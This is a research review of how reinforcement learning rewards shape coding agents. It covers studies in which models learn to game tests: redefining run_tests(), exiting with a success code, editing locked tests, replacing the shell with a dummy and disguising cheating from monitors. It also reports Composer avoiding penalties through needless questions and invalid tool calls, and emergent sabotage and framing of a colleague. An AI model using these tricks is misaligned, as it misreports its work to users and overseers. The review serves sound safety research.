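According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the DeepSWE project used verified task completion as its only reward. With a reward like this, an agent loses nothing for tidying a module while it fixes a bug. Training can even make such tidying more common, because it credits all the tokens in a successful attempt. If attempts that change more code happen to fix the bug more often, training will reinforce the tendency to change more code.

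Wei and colleagues instead compared the model's patch with the human one, using a standard Python tool that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. The score is twice the amount of matching text divided by the total length of both texts. If the agent reproduced a 1,000-character human patch exactly and added 1,000 characters of tidying, its score would fall from 1 to about 0.67. The model also could gain nothing by making a test pass artificially, because training never ran the tests.

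But if the developer updated a test, the model would score higher by updating it too, even if its prompt prohibited this. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage equally good solutions that look different. They also tried a reward of 1 for exactly matching the human patch and 0 for anything else, which would penalize every unrequested edit. But the model almost never produced an exact match, so its average reward stayed near zero and it had little to learn from.

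A second model can compare the meaning of the patches rather than their wording. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that this produced better code repair than comparing text. This model can recognise a valid alternative, but it might also ignore a small unrequested edit if the main repair is right.

Changing the reward can also create a new weakness. In *Satori-SWE*, training with a reward model improved the code overall but increased syntax errors. Training with a text comparison reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. A rubric that includes "stay within the request" could discourage the shop agent's tidying, but only if the judge is given the user's request and the full list of changes.

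User feedback could in principle cover any rule the user cares about. But like the studies of developers' complaints, it misses violations the user never sees.

### Did Composer's rewards produce more edits or fewer?

Cursor has described how it trained its Composer coding models. In the clearest published example, the reward led Composer to make fewer edits. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its editor Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

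*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its Composer model on live sessions. Cursor converted users' responses into rewards and could release an updated model every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

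If, for illustration, a good edit earned 1, a bad edit earned −1 and a question earned 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being good would have an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent would do better to ask a question. Some of these questions were presumably useful, but the same incentive applies when the request is clear and the task is merely difficult. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change in editing rates through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilise them. They report that the rates would otherwise have fallen sharply.

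Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

These cases are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes agents too eager. Composer's training rewarded any behaviour that avoided a penalty, which in these cases meant doing less. With a reward based only on test results, the same process could favour doing more, since an agent that only asks a question leaves the tests failing.

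Live training seemed to make users slightly more satisfied. In an experiment with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Neither measure separates broken rules from other problems, and an unrequested edit that nobody noticed would count as one that stayed.

For Composer 2, Cursor based rewards on whether the code was correct, succinct and consistent with good engineering practice. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes extra rewards for style and communication, and penalties for behaviour such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Cursor added more of these rewards and penalties when it spotted new problems during training, such as the model starting to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments.

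Cursor didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, because small differences in behaviour would then count too much when all the attempts were equally correct. For example, if eight attempts pass but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because of their style, the division turns the 0.01 gap into advantages of +1 and −1. That is as large as the gap between passing and failing in the worked example. Without the division, a small penalty for breaking a rule also has only a small effect, even among attempts that all pass.

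Another penalty discourages unnecessary work:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of work adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, an amount that shrinks as the session gets longer. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, an extra unit adds 1 at the start but only 0.1 after 99 units. The penalty might therefore discourage tidying after a quick fix but hardly affect it at the end of a long task. Reading a rule file or asking for permission also adds slightly to the penalty.

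The Composer 2 report describes the reward in enough detail to identify some incentives, but it doesn't provide the measurements needed to tell which had the most effect, or whether the finished model edited too much. Cursor tests its models on questions where they should avoid editing code, and on how well they follow rules and other instructions, but the report doesn't give the scores for either test.

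Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a more precise way to correct individual mistakes. In a long session, one bad tool call barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint where the model made the mistake, records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn, and trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this for coding style and communication, among other things. The same method could in principle insert a reminder just before an agent edits a forbidden file, although someone would still have to detect the edit.

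### Do hidden or locked tests remove the incentive?

Developers can keep the tests that determine the reward where the agent can't see or change them. The shop agent could still change the expected refund in tests/, but this wouldn't increase the reward because the scoring program would use its own copy of the tests. If attempts that broke the rule passed only as often as those that followed it, one time in four, both sums of advantages would be zero.

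This removes the reward for editing the test without adding a reward for obeying the rule. A model that already had a habit of editing tests could keep it, unless the wasted work made its attempts longer or less successful. Hidden tests also make it harder to earn the reward with a special case for 5.01, but only if they use different inputs from the visible tests.

Locking the test files stops an agent from editing them only if it can't remove the lock. Lim and Neo's agents often tried to unlock protected files. If a training environment lets an agent change file permissions and then rewards it for passing, it teaches the agent to unlock files. If the lock always holds but failed attempts aren't penalized, the agent has little reason to stop trying. Locking a test file also doesn't prevent the agent from writing a special case for the tests elsewhere in the program.

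Neither defence covers rules unrelated to tests. Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md also prohibits new libraries and requires approval before any change to the payment module. An agent could add a library, rewrite the payment code without asking and still pass every hidden test without cheating. If breaking those rules makes it more likely to pass, the reward still favours breaking them. Hidden tests might even encourage some unrequested work, because an agent that can't see what they check may handle cases the user never mentioned.

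Cursor encountered workarounds that didn't involve changing the tests, so locking the tests would not have prevented them. For some Composer 2.5 tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working codebase, asked the model to rebuild it, and based the reward on the project's tests. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct part of an external library. Cursor calls this reward hacking, but it doesn't mention any rule against using those files, so the model may not have broken any rule.

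Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognise a training environment and behave differently there than in production. This makes it hard to use workarounds seen in training to predict what an agent will do in a real project. Cassano gave no figures, and measuring what carries over requires testing the trained models.

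To make the rules matter during training, developers need to check whether the agent follows them. For "do not edit tests/", a script can compare the folder before and after each attempt. It would catch nearly every lasting edit, so in the worked example a penalty only slightly above 0.5 would be enough. A rule such as "ask before making a major change" is harder to check, because the checker has to determine what counts as major and whether the user has already agreed.

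## What happens when models are trained on tests they can cheat?

Rewarding a model for passing tests should make it cheat more if cheating helps it pass. Researchers have checked this by training models on coding tasks with a known loophole and comparing them with models trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed.

### Opening and closing a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The scoring relied on a function called run_tests(), which the model could redefine in its answer to bypass the tests. The researchers did not prompt or fine-tune the model to do this.

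The training was run ten times, with 400 updates of 256 attempts each. The model learned to cheat in all ten runs, and usually more of its answers used the loophole than solved the problem. With the loophole closed, the same training made the model better at solving the problems. The loophole was the only difference, so it must have caused the cheating.

Cheating was also less common when the problems were easier. At the start, the model solved about 20% of the original set. When the researchers mixed in enough easier problems to raise this initial rate to 49%, only 60% of runs ended in cheating, and it began about 70 updates later on average. This is consistent with how the reward works, because cheating has less of an advantage when honest attempts often pass.

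Agents also find such shortcuts in training systems that weren't designed to test for cheating. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before the system had defences. Agents also read the git history, where the real fix may be stored, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. At these rates, training has many chances to reinforce cheating. The system now withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits to them.

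### Training against a written prohibition

The evidence above doesn't show that rewards can overcome an explicit rule. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The system prompt described three ways to fool the testing software, such as ending the program with a success code before any test could fail. Five versions of the prompt ranged from requesting these tricks to prohibiting them.

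All four models learned to cheat. Prohibiting the tricks delayed the cheating and made it less common, but did not prevent it. Models trained with a prohibition often did not mention the trick in the reasoning they wrote before answering, or presented it as legitimate. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the tricks as reward hacks after training, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

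The tasks were so hard that almost no answers passed a stricter check that the tricks couldn't fool. A model that obeyed the prohibition would therefore have earned almost no reward for passing the tests. Ordinary training usually includes tasks that the model can solve honestly, so the pressure to cheat should be weaker there.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar result with four other models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters. They described the tricks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most of the training settings, although in one run the model later stopped.

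In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. They then took a model that had learned to cheat and continued training it with a prompt that said it must never do so. Its cheating and reward both fell, but soon rose again while the prohibition was still in place. The model never mentioned the prohibition in its transcripts, even when the researchers worded it much more strongly.

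The initial drop suggests that the model could understand and follow the rule. Further training then removed most of the effect, as the reward explanation predicts for a rule like "do not edit tests/". But the researchers did not check whether the model also became less likely to follow unrelated rules, so it may have learned to ignore only that kind of warning.

A rule taught in earlier training wasn't much more effective. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used artificial documents, example answers and a reward for following the rules to teach OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained the resulting models and the original on coding tasks with loopholes.

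After this training, the original model cheated on 38% of separate coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, up from 3%. The models that had learned the rule also learned to cheat. Using about a quarter of the training material to keep rewarding the models for following the rules did not reduce the cheating. That material consisted of single questions and answers, so what the models learned from it may not have carried over to long coding sessions. The rule still had some effect on short writing tasks with exploitable grading, where the models that had learned it cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training.

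In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The models with the rules still learned to answer, but 92% of their harmful answers followed an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". After the rules were put back in the prompt, the rate of harmful answers remained far above its earlier level.

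The rules were in the prompt, and rewards had changed how the models responded to them, so a missing or unclear rule can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers rewarded those harmful answers deliberately, whereas developers of coding agents normally reward rule-breaking only by accident.

### Why penalties often fail

Wong and colleagues penalised cheating during training, using two kinds of monitor to detect it. One was a larger language model that read each answer, and the other was a probe that checked the trained model's internal activity for signs of cheating. With either penalty, most runs still ended in cheating.

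The model had learned to cheat in ways that the monitors missed. When a language model was monitoring, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with printed, labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These features made the cheating look more like ordinary work.

For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, a cheating answer earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. This monitor suppressed cheating better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Calculations of the necessary penalty usually assume a fixed chance of detection, but a model can learn to reduce that chance during training. More capable judges worked better because they lost less accuracy during training.

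*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) changed the advantages that determine each training update, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. This substantially reduced cheating in two small Qwen models and restored their coding performance.

A persuasive explanation could help a model get away with breaking rules that take judgment to enforce, such as staying within the scope of a request, but it can't fool a script that checks whether the test files changed.

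### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Anthropic's November 2025 study is the best-known evidence that learning to cheat on coding tasks can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic started with a pretrained model and told it about three ways to cheat, either in artificial documents or in the prompt. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training where those cheats could work. The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research or cooperating with malicious users.

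In Anthropic's experiment, the documents alone did not make the model misbehave, which suggests that the later training caused the misbehavior. Although the tasks came from production, the amount of cheating was not representative of it. Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the tricks without documents or hints. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often production training teaches it to.

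Attempts to reproduce the spread with open models have had mixed results. In the most successful attempt, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat.

| Study | Models | How they learned of the tricks | Misbehaviour outside coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Documents or prompt | Strong and consistent |
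| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, or documents and prompt | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Prompt, documents or both | Patchy |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Found them during training | Almost none |

In Jose and Stastny's training runs where models learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached about 100%, and misbehaviour elsewhere rose at the same time. It did not rise in runs where models failed to learn to cheat. Models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed also misbehaved less than the models that cheated.

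Golechha and colleagues made the same comparison. Most of the increase they found came from two invented office scenarios, one in which the model could disrupt a system that monitored it and another in which it could frame a colleague. In one run, an Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time. But the Olmo model trained without loopholes also got slightly worse, so cheating may not explain the whole result.

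Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated more often on new coding tasks, including some quite unlike those in training, but they often missed shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers. The researchers think the models learned a set of useful tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without becoming badly behaved in general. Both models did become misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, so they weren't immune to this kind of change.

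It isn't clear why the studies disagree. They used different models, tasks and training methods, and some models had already been trained on documents about reward hacking. For coding agents, the more relevant finding is that cheating spreads to new coding tasks, and the evidence for that is much more consistent.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from bad behaviour by asking for that behaviour in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it when fine-tuning models on examples. To keep a model from learning to write code that works only on the visible tests, they changed the training prompts to request such code. When the trained model was later prompted without that request, it was less likely to write code of this kind. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four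 settings they tested, without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach.

A model given permission to cheat may still cheat constantly during reinforcement learning, but Anthropic found that the permission greatly reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere. Jose and Stastny reproduced this result. Their prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", and models trained with it scored about the same on tests of misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in other models.

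The prompt's wording could matter because it changes which behaviour the reward reinforces. Suppose the online shop's agent is in training with the rule "do not edit tests/" in its prompt. It edits the refund test, passes and earns a reward. Because it both edited a test and disobeyed a rule, training could strengthen either tendency. If the prompt had permitted the edit, the agent would have earned the same reward without disobeying. If an agent trained with permission later followed other rules better than the first agent did, the first agent had probably become more willing to break rules in general, as well as learning to edit tests.

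The published results don't establish that. They mostly measured things like sabotage and hostility to humans, and there are other ways to explain the improvement:

- The model may associate cheating with being a bad character, as Anthropic proposed. Permission would break that association without changing how the model treats rules.
- Permission makes the model cheat more from the start, leaving less for training to change. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also worked better as inoculation.
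- The model may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, still misbehaved under various other system prompts, including a benign one.

Jose and Stastny also trained models on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of it, but after learning to cheat they behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. This counts against the idea that believing cheating is acceptable is enough to prevent such behaviour. An instruction in the training prompt could have a special effect that the documents lack, but the result could also be explained by an association between cheating and bad character that is hard to remove.

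Yudelson and Ivanov partly tested whether rewarding disobedience teaches a model that rules don't matter. They trained a model to cheat despite a strong prohibition, which should have made its general behaviour worse if it had learned that lesson. Their tests of misbehaviour showed almost no change. However, the model had already learned to cheat before the prohibition appeared, and the tests did not measure ordinary rule-following. A better test would be to train one model with permission to cheat and another with a prohibition, then give both an unrelated rule such as "do not add new libraries".

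### Cheating on impossible tests

Most research on commercial models examines them after training is finished. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions. For example, if the correct answer was 2, a changed test might expect 3. In another version, the original test remained beside the changed one, so the two contradicted each other.

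The prompt told the agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by going against the written task, so the researchers used the pass rate as the cheating rate. For the repository tasks, they removed any changed test that the original correct solution or an empty patch could pass. This left 349 tasks from real repositories, plus 103 programming contest problems.

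On repository tasks with contradictory tests, the eight models cheated 38% of the time on average. Results for three of them show how much the instructions and the harness mattered:

| Setting | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser prompt | 66% | Not reported | 55% |
| Strict prompt, with an option to ask for human help | 9% | 12% | Much smaller reduction |

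On the version with a single incorrect test, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of repository tasks but only 2.9% of contest problems.

The stricter wording had a much larger effect on the contest problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the agents to "pass all tests" and not to modify them, so an agent that added a special case was arguably following instructions. The high rates under that prompt are therefore weak evidence that agents ignore rules.

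Results from the option to ask for help also suggest that many agents cheated because they had no other way to end the task. The strict prompt included an instruction to stop, but the harness kept reporting failed tests and requesting another attempt. When agents could end the session with a specific phrase, the two OpenAI models used it in most cases where they would otherwise have cheated. Project maintainers could similarly tell agents exactly how to report a rule that prevents them from finishing.

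When Claude models cheated, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time, despite being told not to. That share and Opus 4.1's cheating rate together suggest that Opus 4.1 broke this rule in very roughly 40% of these runs. GPT-5 and o3 more often got around the tests without editing them. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory checks both passed.

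Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked especially well for Opus 4.1, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases into the program to pass the tests.

Later research also found high rates. On tasks that involved optimising kernels, which are small, performance-critical programs, *SpecBench* (2026) found reward hacking in 70.5% of runs by GPT-5.1-Codex and 84.0% of runs by Claude Opus 4.5. Rates were lower on the other benchmark it used. Asking the agents to review their own work reduced the average rate on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 61.5% at one setting, but similar settings brought no improvement. The tasks differ too much from those in *ImpossibleBench* to show whether newer models cheat more.

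### Why a finished model can't reveal the cause

*ImpossibleBench* tested GPT-5 after all its training, so the results can't show how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning. To measure that, outsiders would need a copy of GPT-5 from just before that stage, which they don't have. The model might have learned from public code to adjust tests, and messages about failed tests could then have prompted it to do so. Comparing GPT-5 with an older model doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two also differ in size, data and other training.

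Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating in more capable models. Reinforcement learning might explain that, but more capable models are also better at finding ways to satisfy contradictory tests. The newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so cheating doesn't simply increase with each generation. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating in harnesses with more tools. They suspect this is because developers mostly train models in such harnesses, but they had no earlier versions of the models to check this with.

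Khursheed and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their model on part of *ImpossibleBench* before and after training it. The 3% and 38% rates come from the same model on the same tasks, so the training must have caused the rise. However, OpenAI had already post-trained the model, so the 3% rate was measured after some reinforcement learning. Every coding task in the new training had a loophole. Commercial training presumably contains fewer loopholes and more penalties for misconduct, so its effect could be much smaller.

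### From fooling a grader to exceeding a user's request

When the shop agent edits the refund test, it both cheats a check and exceeds its permission, but many overeager actions don't involve a check. An agent doesn't pass more tests by deleting an old credentials file, or by changing code when the user only asked a question. To blame reward hacking for these actions, researchers would need evidence that a model trained to cheat becomes more likely to take them.

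None of these experiments measured both cheating and such unrequested actions in the same model before and after training. The tests of wider misbehaviour are a poor substitute. In the scenario about framing a colleague, the model harms someone to gain influence, whereas an overeager agent is still trying to help the user.

The closest attempt is a task in which Yudelson and Ivanov gave a model the chance to use more processors than it was allowed. The model cheated more on this task as training went on, but mainly by doing long calculations before the timer started. It had learned to get a better score, but had not necessarily become more willing to take resources it wasn't allowed.

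Some of the tricks involve changes far outside the task, which gives some reason to expect a connection. In one training environment, GPT-OSS-120b replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. Training rewarded this, though it would be a serious overeager action on a user's machine. An agent with that habit might also alter a user's settings to get past an obstacle.

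But Yudelson and Ivanov saw essentially no bad behaviour in tests without a clear or guessable reward. That suggests the habit might carry over to tasks where editing a locked test file would get the agent a passing result, but not to a session in which the user only asks questions. Some side effects may occur even without cheating. Khursheed and colleagues found that training one of their models on ordinary bug fixes, without deliberate loopholes, also made it lie more on a test of honesty.

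Training on coding tasks can also help agents keep track of requirements. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that sometimes built most of a feature but dropped a required constraint. After reinforcement learning, it first worked out what had to change and what had to keep working, then edited the code. The examples come from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they were likely to show improvement. They also involve requirements for the finished code, and a model could get better at meeting those without getting better at asking for permission.

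Lim and Neo's tests could help show whether learning to cheat makes models overeager. Researchers could train one copy of a model on coding tasks with loopholes and another on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. They would then test both copies and the original model in two situations, one with a locked file and a written rule, and one with a user who only asks questions. If only the copy trained with loopholes made more unrequested changes in both situations, that would support a link from cheating to overeagerness. If that copy bypassed more locks but still left the code alone when asked a question, it would have learned something narrower about getting past obstacles. If both copies made more unrequested changes than the original, the cause would more likely be something else about training on coding tasks.

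## Does reinforcement learning weaken instruction following in general?

Learning to cheat on tests can explain why an agent edits a test, but not why it would break a rule unrelated to passing. Those violations would make more sense if training for correct answers weakened instruction following in general. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect in mathematics, where a program can check both whether an answer is correct and whether it follows simple instructions about how to write it.

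### Maths problems with extra instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called MathIF. It contains 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one to three extra instructions, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese, staying under 500 words or ending with a set phrase. A program checks each instruction, and a response passes only if it follows all of them. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, passed on 50.7% of the problems.

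That score doesn't show the effect of training, so Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models. They distilled each model by fine-tuning it on about 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. They also used reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding correct answers, either after distillation or instead of it. The table shows how often each version followed all its instructions.

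| Starting model | Before training | Distillation | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

Reinforcement learning on its own lowered the instruction-following score of all four models. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop, losing 5.5 points while its maths accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%. The other three models lost between two and eight problems out of 420, which could easily be chance. When reinforcement learning followed distillation, it changed the score by at most three problems in either direction. Distillation, which trains a model to copy long solutions, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about half, more than rewarding it for correct answers did.

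All four models started with low scores, which couldn't fall very far. Coding agents usually follow instructions much better than that before reinforcement learning begins, so their scores could fall further, but their instruction following may also be better established.

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that reinforcement learning on maths improved average instruction following. They trained two models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on IFEval, a standard test with checkable instructions about format, length and keywords. The average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also in the table, where its MathIF score fell.

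The two studies used different training problems, and most IFEval requests have nothing to do with maths. Training on maths might make a model worse at following instructions when it solves maths problems, but not on other requests. It may also teach a model that has only been pretrained to write complete, orderly answers, which would help it pass format checks. Wei, Su and colleagues also tested models on MathIF, where gains in maths or instruction following only partly carried over to correct responses that also followed the instructions. This shows that the two skills don't combine automatically, but doesn't explain why the two studies' averages moved in opposite directions.

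Wei, Su and colleagues also had the models answer each prompt 32 times and measured the share of prompts with at least one success. For Qwen3-8B-Base on IFEval, that share fell by 9.8 points even though the average score rose. The model had become more reliable on some prompts, but on others it had gone from occasional success to none. The same happened with both models on a second test of instruction following. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

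### Does longer reasoning make models forget?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and training on hard problems often makes this working longer. In MathIF, models followed fewer instructions when their working was longer. But harder problems also require longer working, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length caused the drop.

Fu and colleagues therefore varied response length directly by giving a small distilled model further reinforcement learning with a different length limit in each run. Responses over the limit received no reward.

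| Limit on response length | Followed all instructions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

Instruction following improved slightly with the shortest reasoning limit and got worse with the longest. With 420 problems, either change could be due to chance. Still, reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to reduce instruction following much, and its effect may depend on how long it lets the model reason.

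Repeating the instructions just before the answer had a larger effect. Without any retraining, it raised the share of responses in which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction from 43.8% to 59.3%, but it lowered the share of problems the model solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. In many of the failures, the model had therefore lost track of instructions it was able to follow.

This suggests how the reward and context explanations could combine. Training may reward long reasoning because it solves more problems, and that reasoning may then put more text between a rule the model read at the start and its later actions. If the shop agent edits a test for this reason, a reminder just before the edit could help, even though training contributed to the lapse.

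### Instructions about the reasoning itself

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. Six open reasoning models received 300 questions with instructions such as "reason only in French" or "use no commas when reasoning". On average, the models followed the instructions 15.6% of the time in their reasoning, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final answer. The best model, a large version of Qwen3, followed them about 25% of the time in its reasoning and 78.7% of the time in its answers.

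None of the models ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or in the JSON data format when told to. Kwon and colleagues also set strict word limits, each chosen so that a model would stay under it about 20% of the time without being asked.

A reward for correct answers could produce this gap, because it doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written. But *ReasonIF* tested finished models, so it can't show that reinforcement learning made them worse. The models may never have learned to follow instructions about their reasoning. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned one model on examples of reasoning that followed such instructions, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%.

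These results have little bearing on forbidden actions. An agent that can't avoid commas in its reasoning may still obey a rule against touching a folder. An agent can also consider editing a test in its reasoning without touching the file, or repeat a rule accurately there and then break it, as Kimi K3 did with the locked file. Whether an agent breaks a project rule depends on the tool call that follows, so the 57.3% for final answers is the closer comparison, though still a loose one.

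### Rewarding the instructions

Researchers can also reward a model for following instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used a method they call IF-RLVR, in which they added checkable constraints to ordinary requests and based the reward on how many the response satisfied. To test whether the skill carried over, they built IFBench, which has 58 kinds of constraint that were not in the training data.

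After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, whose constraints it had been trained on, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently make models ignore instructions.

Skill at following one constraint didn't transfer perfectly, even to similar constraints. Models trained on one range of length limits (say, 20 to 40 sentences) and tested on another (fewer than 20) did consistently worse than models trained on the range used in the test. A rule about which files to edit differs from a sentence limit much more than two sentence limits differ from each other.

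*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extended the reward to instructions that a short program can't check. A program scored length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model scored requirements such as style. The reward was the average of the two scores. The 22,000 training requests averaged 6.2 constraints each.

After this training, an earlier version of Tülu 3 improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench, which tests whether models follow system prompts. The SysBench gain is encouraging for standing instructions such as those in a rule file, because the training material contained only single exchanges in English and wasn't designed around system prompts.

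Peng and colleagues found no general loss of other abilities. The Tülu model's score on a school-maths test rose from 78.8% to 83.4%, and its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.0%. A second model, already trained to reason, scored 1.4 points lower on hard maths but higher on several other tests.

These studies fit the idea that reinforcement learning improves the behaviour it rewards and may weaken other behaviour. The improvement is well supported, but the weakening is less consistent, since training on maths lowered instruction following in one study and raised it on average in another. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list weaker instruction following as a possible side effect of this training, but they consider such side effects neither inevitable nor unique to it. They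 recommend that developers either reward instruction following or test it separately.

### Compliant answers with nothing in them

Rewarding a model for meeting constraints can itself lead to reward hacking. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required a long answer that included certain words. Their trained model repeated "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" throughout its response instead of working out the price.

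Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of responses. They then added a reward model that scored the whole response. If a response met at least some of its constraints, it gained an extra point when this score was high and lost half a point when the score was low. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, compared with 44.6% without the added reward.

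In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation. When the request also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but three judge models rated its quality 2 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for the original explanation.

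Training models in five settings and rewarding them only for satisfying constraints raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%. Answer quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

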